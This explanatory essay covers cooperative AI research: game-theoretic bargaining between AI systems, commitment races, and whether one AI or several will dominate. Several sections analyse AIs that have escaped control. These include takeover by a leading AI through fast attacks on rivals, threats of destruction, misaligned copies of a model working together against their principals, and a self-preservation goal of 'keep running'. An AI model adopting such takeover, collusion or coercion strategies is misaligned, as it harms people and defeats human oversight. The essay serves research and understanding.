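# Why it matters that AI systems cooperate and bargain well with other AI systems

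## What does it mean for an AI to act well towards other AIs?

Cooperative AI is a field of research on how AI systems can reach outcomes that are better for everyone involved than conflict or deadlock. It took shape around 2020 and draws on game theory, economics and AI safety. Most work on AI safety has tried to make one AI do what one human wants. Cooperative AI studies situations where several AIs serve different people, or have goals of their own, and can gain or lose from one another's choices.

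*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) gives an example with two self-driving cars that can each take the autobahn or the beachfront road. If they take different roads, the trip is worth 6 points to the passenger on the autobahn and 2 to the passenger on the beachfront. If both take the autobahn, they slow each other down and each passenger gets 3. If both take the beachfront, each gets 0. Suppose that each car wants exactly what its passenger wants and never miscalculates. The autobahn is then better for each car whatever the other does (6 against 0, or 3 against 2). Even if the cars can talk first, each may well propose that the other take the beachfront. If neither gives way, both take the autobahn and each passenger gets 3. Tossing a coin for the autobahn would have given each passenger 4 on average.

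Both cars were capable and intent-aligned. Capability is how well an AI achieves whatever it is trying to achieve, and both cars planned perfectly. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, described intent alignment on the podcast AXRP (2021) as the quality of an AI that aims at whatever its user wants done. Each car did this for its principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf an AI acts. But the cars lacked skill at striking a deal with a party that wants something else, and perhaps the disposition to look for one. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) describes alignment as a "vertical" problem, between a principal and the machine below, and cooperation as a "horizontal" one, between principals whose wishes all count.

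Real AI agents already lose value in this way. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) simulated groups of four to sixteen researchers sharing an overnight budget of AI usage that was too small for all their jobs. When a single agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 handled everyone's requests, the group got 64% of the maximum value possible within the budget. When each researcher had their own Opus 5 agent, and the agents could message one another, the group got 30%. Failed bargaining doesn't explain the whole drop, since many agents in the larger teams never acted. The scores are also for the group as a whole, so some researchers may have done better with their own agents. But the experimenters chose tasks that current models can do alone, so the problem lay in how the agents interacted.

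### Two games

In game theory, a game is a situation in which each player's result depends on the others' choices as well as its own. Games range from those in which the players want the same thing to those, like chess, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. Between these are mixed-motive games, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. *Cooperate to Compete* (2026) opens with an example, an imagined G20 summit at which states' AI agents negotiate alongside human diplomats. Each agent has to cooperate enough to avoid deadlock and compete enough to serve its country.

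Pure conflict is rarer than AI's most famous victories suggest. Those victories came in chess, go and two-player poker, where the players have no reason to cooperate. Dafoe and colleagues point out that there are 144 distinct games in which two players have two moves each and only rank the outcomes from best to worst, and that the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. They also found that 10 to 15% of machine-learning papers' citations of multi-agent work went to games of pure conflict, compared with 2% for economics papers.

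A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves at least one party better off and none worse off. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing only their own. Players can be in a Nash equilibrium even when a Pareto improvement is available. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, shown here with the payoffs from *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020). The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

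| Prisoner's Dilemma | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| A defects | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

A does better by defecting whatever B does. If B cooperates, A gets 0 instead of −1, and if B defects, A gets −2 instead of −3. The same is true for B, so both defect and each get −2, when they could each have had −1 by cooperating. Political scientists have long modelled arms races this way, with each side building weapons although both would prefer that neither did.

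Sourbut and colleagues prove that even when two agents are each perfectly aligned with their principals and always make their own best replies, the loss can come arbitrarily close to the full difference between the best and worst conceivable results. Suppose that in a Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 100 points, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 101 while the other player gets 0. Defecting gives a player exactly one point more than cooperating, whatever the other does, so both defect. Each loses 99 points compared with mutual cooperation, in a game whose payoffs span only 101.

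This is a worst case. In the small random games that Sourbut and colleagues also generated, alignment helped the principals more than capability did, because small games are easy to coordinate in. Nobody knows which kind of game powerful AIs will mostly face, but the proof shows that agents' loyalty and cleverness don't guarantee good results.

Chicken has a different structure. Two drivers head straight for each other, and the one who swerves loses face.

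| Chicken | B swerves | B drives on |
|---|---|---|
| A swerves | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| A drives on | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Clifton separates two motives for defecting, greed and fear. Greed is the gain from defecting against someone who cooperates, and fear is the gain from defecting against someone who defects. The Prisoner's Dilemma has both, but Chicken has only greed, since nobody wants to drive on against a driver who will not swerve. Chicken has two equilibria in which one driver swerves and the other drives on, and each driver prefers the one in which the other swerves. In a third equilibrium, both drivers choose at random. With these payoffs, each drives on one time in ten, so they crash one time in a hundred.

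A driver can do better than gambling by throwing the steering wheel out of the window where the other driver can see it. This is a credible commitment, which means the driver has bound their future actions in a way that others have good reason to believe. The other driver's best response is then to swerve, but if both throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash.

Commitment looks far more benign in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a player who can bind itself to cooperate if and only if the other does removes the other's reason to defect. The two cars need a similar commitment, because the car that loses the coin toss gets 2 on the beachfront and could get 3 by breaking its promise.

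A threat is also a commitment to harm the other party unless it gives in. Carrying out a threat usually harms the threatener too, so, like war, it tends to leave both sides worse off than some deal would have. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing extreme suffering, calls this costly conflict. Its *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022) defines the term as any outcome that all the agents involved would have exchanged for some other one. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses "conflict" a little more broadly, for any outcome of a mixed-motive game in which some agent could have done better without any other doing worse. That includes an exhausted fishery as well as a war.

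### Skill and kindness

There are two ways to make AIs treat each other better, and writers on the subject do not always distinguish them. One is to improve an AI's ability to get what it wants by agreement, without changing its preferences. Dafoe and colleagues, who take agents' basic preferences as given, call for better understanding of other agents, better communication, better means of commitment, and institutions that support all three. The other is to change what the AI wants. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) also calls this cooperative AI, and its examples of a cooperative disposition include helping strangers and having an "intrinsic interest in others achieving their goals".

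The cars show why the difference matters. Two kind cars that each leave the autobahn to the other will meet on the beachfront, where both passengers get nothing. One kind car that always yields to a selfish one brings its passenger 2 instead of 3, and the passenger may fairly ask whose car it is. An AI that gives weight to the other side's goals for their own sake has, to that extent, stopped working only for its principal. Skill raises no such problem as long as it goes into finding deals that both principals prefer. (An agent can also use it to make better threats, which is a problem of another kind.)

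Hammond and colleagues suggest making AI systems less vengeful and less prone to treat every encounter as zero-sum. An AI could meet this standard without caring about its rival, as long as it didn't enjoy the rival's loss or assume that one side has to lose. Most principals would probably accept this, since a spiteful AI might sacrifice their interests to hurt a rival.

Sourbut and colleagues show that fully capable, cooperative and aligned agents will reach an outcome where nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. There are usually many such outcomes, some much better for one principal than for another, so even perfect skill doesn't determine who gets what. The agents may weigh the principals' interests differently than an outside judge of their welfare would.

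### Whom an AI might have to deal with

So far we have discussed how an AI deals with other AIs close at hand. This is the first of two settings in which people worry about how AIs treat each other. Researchers call it a multipolar world, meaning one in which several AIs, or several groups using AI, hold comparable power at the same time. They can talk, trade, spy on each other and fight.

The second setting involves agents so distant that no signal will ever pass between them and anyone on Earth. A large enough universe may contain such agents. Some decision theorists think they could still trade with or threaten each other "acausally", with each predicting what the other would do and acting on the prediction.

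Lukas Finnveden's list of "other actors" in Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024) covers both settings. He assumes that people have failed to align their AIs and that a misaligned AI has real power or a good chance of getting it. That AI may have to deal with humanity. There might be a period when such AIs have escaped control but people still have a chance of winning, and a settlement could then leave both sides better off than a war. The list also includes aliens, whether the AI can reach them or can deal with them only acausally, and other misaligned AIs on Earth, if several groups of them gain power at around the same time.

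Finnveden gives two reasons to care how an AI that has escaped its makers' control treats aliens. The first is that some fraction of them, possibly a small one, would have values that overlap a good deal with human values. The second is evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), the idea that your choice is evidence of what similar agents elsewhere choose, which may give people a reason to take distant agents' values into account. He thinks the case for caring about other misaligned AIs is weaker, though some of them might share a few human values or care a little about people. By "better" interactions he means ones that leave the other party better off by its own standards, especially where this does not put the AI at a significant disadvantage.

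Finnveden calls this a backup plan and thinks it is much worse than aligning the AI. Still, cooperation between AIs matters whether or not alignment succeeds. An AI that serves its principal needs to deal well with others for the principal's sake, and even if an AI serves nobody, how much damage it does to everyone else can vary.

### Three agendas from 2020

Three documents set out the field within a single year, each motivated by a different fear. The first was Clifton's, which came from the Center on Long-Term Risk in January. It concerned "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Clifton feared destructive conflict, coercion and long-lasting social dilemmas between actors with such AI. The losses from a failed bargain may grow with the power of the bargainers, and AIs may be able to make binding commitments,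 rewrite themselves and model one another in ways that people cannot.

In June, Critch and Krueger (2020) addressed the risk of human extinction in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*. They argued that safety research had concentrated on one person delegating to one AI, and that this arrangement would not last. Once it worked, they expected outsiders to want a share of control, the makers to want to sell copies, and rivals to want to build their own. As a warning, they cited the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, a product of trading algorithms run by competing firms. As a reason for hope, they cited the treaty that banned ozone-destroying chemicals only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. They did not say which precedent AI would follow, and argued only that it is wise to prepare before the world becomes unstable.

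In December 2020, Dafoe and colleagues focused more on waste than on catastrophe. Their examples were traffic and COVID-19, which by then had killed more than a million people while countries struggled to share data, supplies and costs. Because cooperation depends on inherited conventions and protocols, they also worried that AIs deployed early and without much thought could lock in bad ones.

Of these groups, the Center on Long-Term Risk has the strongest reason to care about this subject. It wants to prevent s-risks, which it defines as risks of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts. In its preface to Clifton's agenda, it suggested that threats against altruistic values, made by powerful AIs or by people with AI's help, may be among the largest sources of expected suffering. An AI that is merely indifferent to people might kill them but has no particular reason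 to make them suffer, whereas a threatener does, because the most effective threat is to do whatever the target most wants to prevent.

The *Alignment Newsletter*, a digest of AI safety research, accepted this reasoning in a comment under the preface. It said the agenda makes sense for someone who thinks extreme suffering is far worse than extinction, since conflict and threats that are carried out are the most plausible causes of such suffering. But if the two outcomes are closer in badness, it argued, other technical work should do more good, because an AI that simply does not care about people is a more likely problem and an easier one to work on.

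One reader replied that suffering on an astronomical scale could arise without conflict or threats. A civilisation spanning galaxies would create it by spending 0.01% of its resources on realistic simulations of nature, or on video games whose characters can suffer. The newsletter's writer agreed and narrowed the claim to cases in which something deliberately optimises for suffering. Another reader objected that some of the agenda's questions, such as when people believe an AI's commitments, matter under nearly any moral view. The writer then revised the comment to say that the work could be quite important for strategy, but still recommended other technical research to people who do not put suffering first.

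## Will several AIs of similar power exist at the same time?

AIs on Earth can only fight or bargain with each other if at least two of them are strong enough to matter. Some researchers expect the first very capable AI to outpace its rivals and end up in control, a unipolar outcome. Others expect a lasting multipolar world. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call this the polarity problem. They ask how likely a single winner is if at least one AI has general intelligence, plans strategically and seeks power.

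The best-known argument for a single winner is based on self-improvement. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that an AI able to improve itself could turn a large enough lead over its competitors into control of the world, because each improvement would make it better at finding the next. AI companies already rely on AI for their research. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports in its data collection *Leading AI companies* that the value of OpenAI researchers' coding-agent use was doubling roughly every month by October 2026.

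The leader would also have a motive to strike early, whatever its goals, because a rival that could later block them is easiest to disable while it is weak.

A single AI could also come about peacefully, by merger. Two AIs could build a joint successor that pursues a compromise between their goals, then hand their resources to it. They would no longer need to use resources to guard against each other. But they would first have to agree on the compromise, which would be a very large bargain, and each would have reason to bluff or threaten for better terms.

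The case for many AIs begins with the number of developers working on the same thing. Ideas spread between them as staff publish and change jobs. A lab can train its model on a rival's outputs, which is known as distillation, and some companies let anyone download their models. Self-improvement may also run into diminishing returns. Research in most fields needs more and more effort for each advance, so a leader may slow down while its followers are still making the easier discoveries. If returns diminish steeply, the result could be a crowd of AIs and not just a few giants, because an edge that is too hard for one AI to gain over everyone else is probably too hard for three or four to gain as well. (People would need aligned AIs in a crowd too, so this is no argument against alignment work.)

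### A race between attack and defence

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein turn the question into a comparison of times. "Takeoff" begins when an AI comes into existence and ends when it is pursuing its own goals and can plan and carry out an attack or a defence. An "attack" is anything that permanently disempowers a rival that has not yet put up a defence. The second AI begins its takeoff later than the first, by a delay called the lag. The first AI wins outright if

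takeoff time + attack time < lag + takeoff time + defence time.

The model assumes that takeoff takes equally long for both AIs, so it cancels out, leaving

attack time < lag + defence time.

So fast self-improvement doesn't produce a single winner by itself. It matters because it can affect the other three times, for instance by making AIs capable enough to attack within days.

With an average lag of 60 days, an attack time of 6 days and a defence time of 3 days, the leader is almost certain to win. With a lag of 15 days and an attack time of 30 days, its chance of winning falls to about 0.3%. Both results assume the true times lie within a few days of these averages, but nobody knows them nearly that precisely.

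The two philosophers argue provisionally that attacks will probably be quicker than defences and also shorter than the lag. Either would be enough to produce a single winner. They draw on cybersecurity, where an attacker needs only one hole that the defender has missed. If each side has the resources to find one hole, they will seldom find the same one. A defender with the resources to find nearly all the holes does much better, so the advantage may shift to the defender as both sides commit more resources.

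A recent case supports their view of attacks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes how GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. An attacker could therefore have exploited these holes even though the defenders had already found them. But breaking into a browser falls far short of permanently disempowering a rival laboratory, let alone a state with an army, and nobody has measured how long such disempowerment would take.

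### How close the leaders are

The lag is easier to estimate. Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into one index of capability and tracks which model ranks first. GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023. Seventeen more models took the lead after it through June 2026. Their median time in first place was about seven weeks, and none stayed there for 100 days. A company can lead for longer when one of its models succeeds another, as OpenAI did for 194 days with o1-mini and then o1.

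In late May 2026, OpenAI's best model scored 159.4 on the index, Google's 156.6 and Anthropic's 156.2, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI also found that the top score has been rising by 14 points a year, so Google and Anthropic were two to three months behind. Even the order is uncertain, because the margins of error overlap and labs don't always release their strongest models.

Other developers are further back. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the frontier as largely a contest between those three American companies, while dozens of Chinese firms build competitive models. One of these firms, the food-delivery company Meituan, trained its model entirely on Chinese chips. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them, while the leading American ones are closed.

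Two government bodies have measured these gaps as well as Epoch AI: CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

| Comparison | Measured on | Period | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models behind US models | General index | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
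| DeepSeek V4 Pro behind US leaders | Nine benchmarks | May 2026 | About 8 months | CAISI |
| Open-weight behind closed | General index | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight behind closed | Hacking tasks | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Open-weight behind closed | Furniture assembly from photos | September 2026 | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight behind closed | Hacking index | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

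The four-month figure is probably too low. It is based on counting an open model as having caught up when the remaining difference could be noise, and open models tend to do worse on tests that their makers have not seen. *How far behind are open models* found that the gap is almost twice as large as public benchmarks suggest, although poor hosting of the open models may explain part of the discrepancy.

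Some observers think China has nearly closed the AI gap with the United States. When the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) described the American lead as all but erased. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

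Kimi K3 beat the best American models in a test of front-end coding but did much worse than them at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached 28.5. The hacking result is more relevant to a contest of attack and defence.

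The gap also looks smaller as a percentage than in months of progress. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that it had almost closed. On Epoch AI's index, open models were an average of 8 points behind closed models in early 2026. That is about 5% of the top score, but nearly seven months of progress at 14 points a year.

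The gap between the United States and China may now be growing. In November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* of a lag of up to nine months, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation. Earnings also suggest a growing gap, as Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI. There is less sign that one of the leading American firms is pulling ahead of the others, although Anthropic's spending on computing power is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

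In late 2026, at least three companies are within a few months of each other, and a second country is perhaps half a year or more behind. Whether that counts as similar power depends on what an AI could do to its rivals with a few months' head start.

### When are two AIs two parties?

The number of parties can differ from the number of AI companies, because one company can run many copies of a model and each copy may work for a different customer. Two AIs need to bargain only if they rank the possible outcomes differently. If they rank them in the same order, they may still get in each other's way, but they have no conflict of interest to settle.

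Copies of one model share the dispositions training gave them and usually differ only in their instructions. If they are intent-aligned, different instructions are enough to make them separate parties. For example, a copy working for a buyer will try to lower the price that a copy working for the seller is trying to raise. Paliskara and colleagues gave their simulated researchers agents that all ran on the same model, and these agents still served the group worse than a single agent did.

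Misaligned copies of a model could act as a single party. Suppose training accidentally gives a model the goal that the world should contain as many computers as possible. Every copy then has this goal, whoever it works for, and the copies could work together against all their principals. But with a goal such as "I should keep running", each copy's goal is about itself, so two copies may compete for the same machine.

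Each copy can also expect the other to reason as it does. This helps in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. It helps less when they need to make different choices, as with the two cars that can take the autobahn or the beachfront. If identical copies drive the cars and each can only toss its own weighted coin, they do best by each taking the autobahn 80% of the time. That gives each passenger 3.2 points on average, compared with 4 from a coin toss that both cars can see.

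AIs from rival firms differ in their training as well as their instructions, so their underlying goals may differ too. But conflicts between them will often come from the people they work for, and a court can enforce many of the deals they make. Rival states have no such court, and each may train its own aims into its AI. But two enemy states could also download the same open-weight model and instruct their copies to work against each other.

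Whether AIs are copies of one another also affects whether people should hope for many of them. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think they should. Suppose each new AI has a 10% chance of sharing human values. If a single AI takes over, humanity has a 10% chance of a good result. In a large population, about 10% of the AIs would share human values, and people could also gain influence by joining coalitions, as small states do. But this works only if the AIs' values vary independently. A thousand copies of one model would have a single 10% chance between them, and models that rival firms train by similar methods may go wrong in similar ways.

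Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also accept that people could die as bystanders in a long war between AIs, and that if such wars were frequent, gambling on a single AI might be safer. Whether several AIs are better than one therefore depends partly on how well those AIs bargain with each other.

### A short overlap may be enough

Even if one AI wins in the end, it may have to deal with rivals first. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, the second AI finishes its takeoff some time after the first. If the first AI's attack takes less time than this lag, it succeeds before the two ever face each other. If the attack takes longer than the lag plus the time the second AI needs to mount a defence, both survive and the world stays multipolar. If the attack's length falls between these two, the world is briefly multipolar before one AI wins.

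Suppose the lag is 49 days, an attack takes 60 days and a defence takes 20. If day 0 is the end of the leader's takeoff, the second AI becomes active on day 49 and would have its defence ready on day 69. The leader strikes on day 60 and wins. But the second AI is active for the eleven days before the strike and may be able to see the attack coming.

It could use that time to bind itself to destroy something the leader values unless the leader calls off the attack. If the leader has already bound itself never to give in to threats, the destruction goes ahead. Software might make such a commitment in moments, and the harm could outlast the AI that caused it. The winner's commitments could also last, so an AI that had rewritten itself to punish anyone who ever opposed it would still do so after its victory.

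If several AIs of similar power coexist for a long time, they will have more occasions for conflict, but they will also have time to build reputations, and people will be able to learn from small failures. If they coexist only briefly, there may be no chance to recover from the first serious failure. The period of risk probably begins well before any AI can disempower the others, because weaker AIs can already negotiate and make threats on behalf of companies and governments. Based on the measured gaps between them, at least three companies would enter this period at almost the same time.

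### If one AI wins

A single dominant AI would have no equal on Earth to fight or bargain with, so conflict between AIs on Earth would stop being a concern, at least for a while. Conflict could become a concern again if the AI sent copies of itself to other stars. Messages between the copies would take years to arrive, and the copies would become rivals if their goals drifted apart.

The second setting does not depend on how many AIs there are on Earth. Distant agents, if they exist, could still make acausal deals with a single dominant AI or threaten it. That AI would probably be better at predicting such agents than any of today's systems, and its control of a whole planet's resources would make it a more attractive partner or target. It might also meet alien civilisations through signals or travel. A single ruler that bargained badly with outsiders could lose everything, whereas one of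 many AIs sharing control of Earth's resources might lose only its own share.

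## Why would capable AIs fight when a deal would leave both better off?

Political scientists asked this question about states long before anyone asked it about AIs. War is expensive and deadly, and both sides know that beforehand. They could have agreed at the start to whatever terms the fighting ends on, and avoided those losses. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) argues that most explanations of war don't show why the two sides fail to do this.

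Suppose A and B both want a prize worth 100 points. If they fight, A has a 60% chance of winning it, and each side loses 10 points in the fighting whether or not it wins. Fighting is then worth 60 − 10 = 50 to A on average, and 40 − 10 = 30 to B. A does better with any deal that gives it more than 50, and B does better with any deal that gives it more than 30, which leaves A less than 70. So both sides prefer any split that gives A between 50 and 70 to a war. Fearon calls these splits the bargaining range. It is 20 points wide because the two sides would lose a total of 20 points in the fighting.

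Some common explanations for fighting don't solve the puzzle. A and B have completely opposed interests in how to divide the prize, yet there is still a range of deals that both prefer to fighting. A has no wish to attack if it can get 60 by talking, even though no police force would stop it. A expects to profit from a war, but it would profit more from a good deal.

Fearon assumes that the two sides can divide the prize, that neither likes gambling for its own sake, and that there is one true probability of victory, even if they disagree about what it is. He finds two convincing reasons why rational states might still fail to reach a deal they both prefer to fighting. Each side may know things that the other doesn't and have reason to lie about them, or the sides may be unable to trust each other to keep a deal. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* applies this list to AIs with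 general intelligence and adds miscoordination, the worst kind of which happens when both sides commit to incompatible demands.

### Bluffing

So far both sides have known the odds. Now suppose only B knows whether it is weak, in which case A wins 60% of the time as before, or strong, in which case A wins 40%. A strong B expects 50 from war, so it rejects any deal that leaves A with more than 50.

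A can demand 50, which B will accept whether it is weak or strong, or 70, which B will accept only if it is weak. (At exactly these figures B is indifferent between the deal and war, but we can assume it takes the deal because A could ask for slightly less.) If A demands 70 and B is strong, they fight, and A gets 40 − 10 = 30 on average. If B is weak with probability p, demanding 70 gets A an average of 70p + 30(1 − p), which is more than 50 whenever p is above one half.

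If A thinks there is a 75% chance that B is weak, it expects 60 points from demanding 70, and the two go to war one time in four. This can happen without either side being stupid, because A makes a good bet and sometimes loses it. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) found a similar pattern when it tested 216 people, several language models and some statistical agents in the same trading games. The statistical agents, which updated their beliefs by Bayes' rule, earned the most by making aggressive proposals that others often rejected.

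A strong B can't convince A just by saying that it is strong, because a weak B would say the same thing. Fearon proves that if talk carries no penalty, A will make the same demand whatever B announces. He gives an example from July 1914, when Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The Russians meant it, but the German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and Berlin discounted the warning.

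B can try to be more convincing by taking a step such as mobilising its army, but this works only if a weaker B would not dare to take it. Often a weaker B would not dare because mobilising might start a war, so B may have to run a real risk of war to prove that it is willing to fight.

Sometimes a side can't show how strong it is without weakening itself. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew more about its own reformed army. To correct Russia's estimate, Japan would have had to explain how it planned to win, which might have stopped the plan from working.

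### Proof instead of talk

Unlike Japan, an AI might be able to prove how strong it is, or how much it minds fighting, by letting another AI inspect its code or a copy of itself. In simple cases, A can learn B's strength just because B is able to prove it. A strong B loses nothing by proving its strength, and gains if A then leaves it any of the savings from peace. Once strong Bs do this, A can infer that a B that offers no proof is weak. If there are many levels of strength, the result is what economists call unraveling: the strongest Bs prove their strength first, then the next strongest do so to avoid being grouped with weaker ones, and so on.

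Proving your strength can fail to prevent a war when the proof also reveals something else. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, describe a country with a weak point in one of two places. Its rival would gain from a sneak attack on the right place but lose more by attacking the wrong one, so it doesn't attack while it can only guess. Inspectors who came to measure the country's army would also find the weak point, so a strong country may refuse inspection. If the rival thinks strength unlikely enough, it then makes a demand that leads to war, even though both countries could have shown each other everything.

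DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is conditional disclosure, in which an agent reveals what it knows only to a party that has bound itself not to misuse it. Each agent hands over a device that reacts to the other's device. If the two match, the device reveals its agent's secrets and plays that agent's part in an agreed outcome. Otherwise, it reveals nothing and punishes the other agent. They prove that agents with such devices can sustain any achievable outcome in which each does at least as well as it would under the others' harshest punishment. This includes outcomes without any waste, which agents often can't reach when they can lie.

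If each program waits to see whether the other will disclose, neither ever finishes. DiGiovanni and Clifton have the programs simulate each other and give each level of simulation a small probability of cooperating unconditionally. The chain of simulations then eventually ends, and each level above cooperates in response. A cheat can occasionally profit from this unconditional cooperation. For the inspection itself, they suggest that each AI put a copy of itself into a sealed box, where the copies read each other's full code and report only what both sides have agreed to reveal. If a copy tries to send out anything more, the box deletes its contents.

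No AI or human institution can do this today, as DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge. An AI would have to prove that the code it showed was the code it was running, and AIs from different companies might not be able to read each other's commitments. The theorem also shows only that a peaceful outcome exists. There are usually many such outcomes, and the AIs still have to settle on the same one.

### Promises that nobody can enforce

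Two sides with the same information can still fight if one of them will later have a reason to break the deal. Fearon's main example is a shift in power between them.

Suppose the prize is worth 100 points this year and another 100 next year, and whoever wins a war this year gets all 200. A has a 30% chance of winning now but will have an 80% chance next year. Each side still loses 10 points if they fight. If B attacks now, it expects 70% of 200, less 10, which is 130. If B waits, A can offer it as little next year as it could then get by fighting, which is 20% of 100, less 10, or 10. Even if A hands over the whole 100 this year, B gets only 110 from peace, so it attacks now.

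Both would have been better off if B had taken 70 each year and A had taken 30. B would have had 140 instead of 130, and A 60 instead of 50. But both knew that A would demand more once it was strong. B feared the peace terms it would then have to accept, rather than an attack by A the next year.

Fearon's general version has endless rounds. A's chance of winning rises from p₁ to p₂ after the first round, c is B's cost of war when the prize in each round counts as 1, and δ (between 0 and 1) measures how much the next round matters compared with this one. B attacks immediately if

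δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)².

For an agent that cares about the next round almost as much as this one, δ is close to 1 and the right-hand side is close to zero. Almost any sudden rise in a rival's power is then reason enough to attack. This is worrying because AIs with very long-term goals would have a δ close to 1. A can reduce this danger, and benefit itself, by giving up some of its future strength, provided that B can check that it has.

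First-strike advantages cause a similar problem. Suppose A and B are dividing something worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting. A wins 75% of the time if it strikes first but only 45% if B does. A can expect 65 from striking first, so it will refrain only if peace gives it at least that much. B wins 55% of the time when it strikes first, so it needs at least 45. Together they need 110, and there is only 100 to share. Repeated dealings don't help, because the victim of the first betrayal may not survive to the second round. Fearon doubted that many wars between states fit this extreme case, and he thought first-strike advantages mostly make other problems worse by narrowing the range of deals both sides would accept. The extreme case may be less rare between AIs. If attacks on a rival AI are much quicker than defences, as Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein provisionally argue, striking first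 could be a large advantage.

Some prizes, such as a throne or a holy site, can't be split. Fearon didn't find this a very convincing explanation for war, since the sides can usually add money to the deal, take turns or draw lots. Mafia families have used lotteries to share out construction contracts. In the original example, a lottery that A wins 60% of the time would be worth 60 to A and 40 to B, which is 10 more than war would be worth to each. But Clifton points out that the loser of the draw has no reason to accept the result. If B loses, it gets nothing, while war would still be worth 30 to it. The obstacle is therefore mostly a lack of trust, rather than the prize itself. The two self-driving cars had the same trouble with their coin toss.

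### Two demands for 60

If AIs could reliably make binding commitments, they could resolve all the conflicts in the last few paragraphs. But that ability also creates a new danger.

Suppose two AIs must divide 100 points, and each locks in a demand for either 60 or 40 before it sees the other's. An AI that demands 40 always gets it, but if both demand 60, both get nothing. If q is the probability that the other AI demands 40, demanding 60 yields 60q points on average, which is more than 40 when q is above two-thirds. So if each AI thinks the other is 70% likely to demand 40, each demands 60, expecting 42 points on average, and both get nothing.

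Both AIs acted sensibly on what they believed, but they were wrong about each other. Neither had a secret about its strength, and neither broke a promise. How sure an AI must be that the other will yield before it demands 60 points depends on how bad a clash would be. If each side would lose 100 points in a clash, the AI would need to be 87.5% sure. If each side would still end up with 20 points, 50% would be enough. Terrible conflicts should therefore be rarer than mild ones, at least between AIs that fear them.

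An AI that waits to see what the other side demands loses its chance to influence that demand, as Anthony DiGiovanni of the Center on Long-Term Risk explains in an earlier post, *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*. Each side therefore has a reason to commit first, like the driver in a game of Chicken who throws out the steering wheel. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo has called this situation a commitment race. DiGiovanni notes that conditional commitments solve the Prisoner's Dilemma because both players want mutual cooperation, but here the AIs want different outcomes.

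### Can't clever commitments fix this?

An AI can commit to a rule that reacts to the other AI's rule, rather than to a fixed demand. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), DiGiovanni gives the example of an AI, Alice, whose program demands everything if it can prove that her rival Bob's program would eventually give in. Otherwise it accepts no less than half, and it fights if they disagree.

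In his model, Alice and Bob first choose their commitments. Each can commit to a whole program or only to limits on it, such as never accepting less than half. Each can also prepare, by thinking or developing new abilities, and can open or close channels for learning about the other's commitments. This phase ends when each knows the one program that the other has committed to. The programs then exchange demands and declare what they will do if talks fail. If the demands are compatible, Alice and Bob divide the resource. If the programs lock in incompatible demands, each carries out its fallback, which may be to walk away or to fight.

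An AI may want to know less about its rival. Bob gains by committing to a high demand only if he expects Alice to learn of it and act differently. If she shows him that she can't learn of it, he has less reason to commit. But Bob may also be showing Alice that he can't learn of her commitments.

DiGiovanni leaves private information and doubts about credibility out of the model, so neither can explain any conflict that remains. In a follow-up post, *Taboo “equilibrium”* (2026), he goes through the ways Bob might try to make sure his demands fit Alice's.

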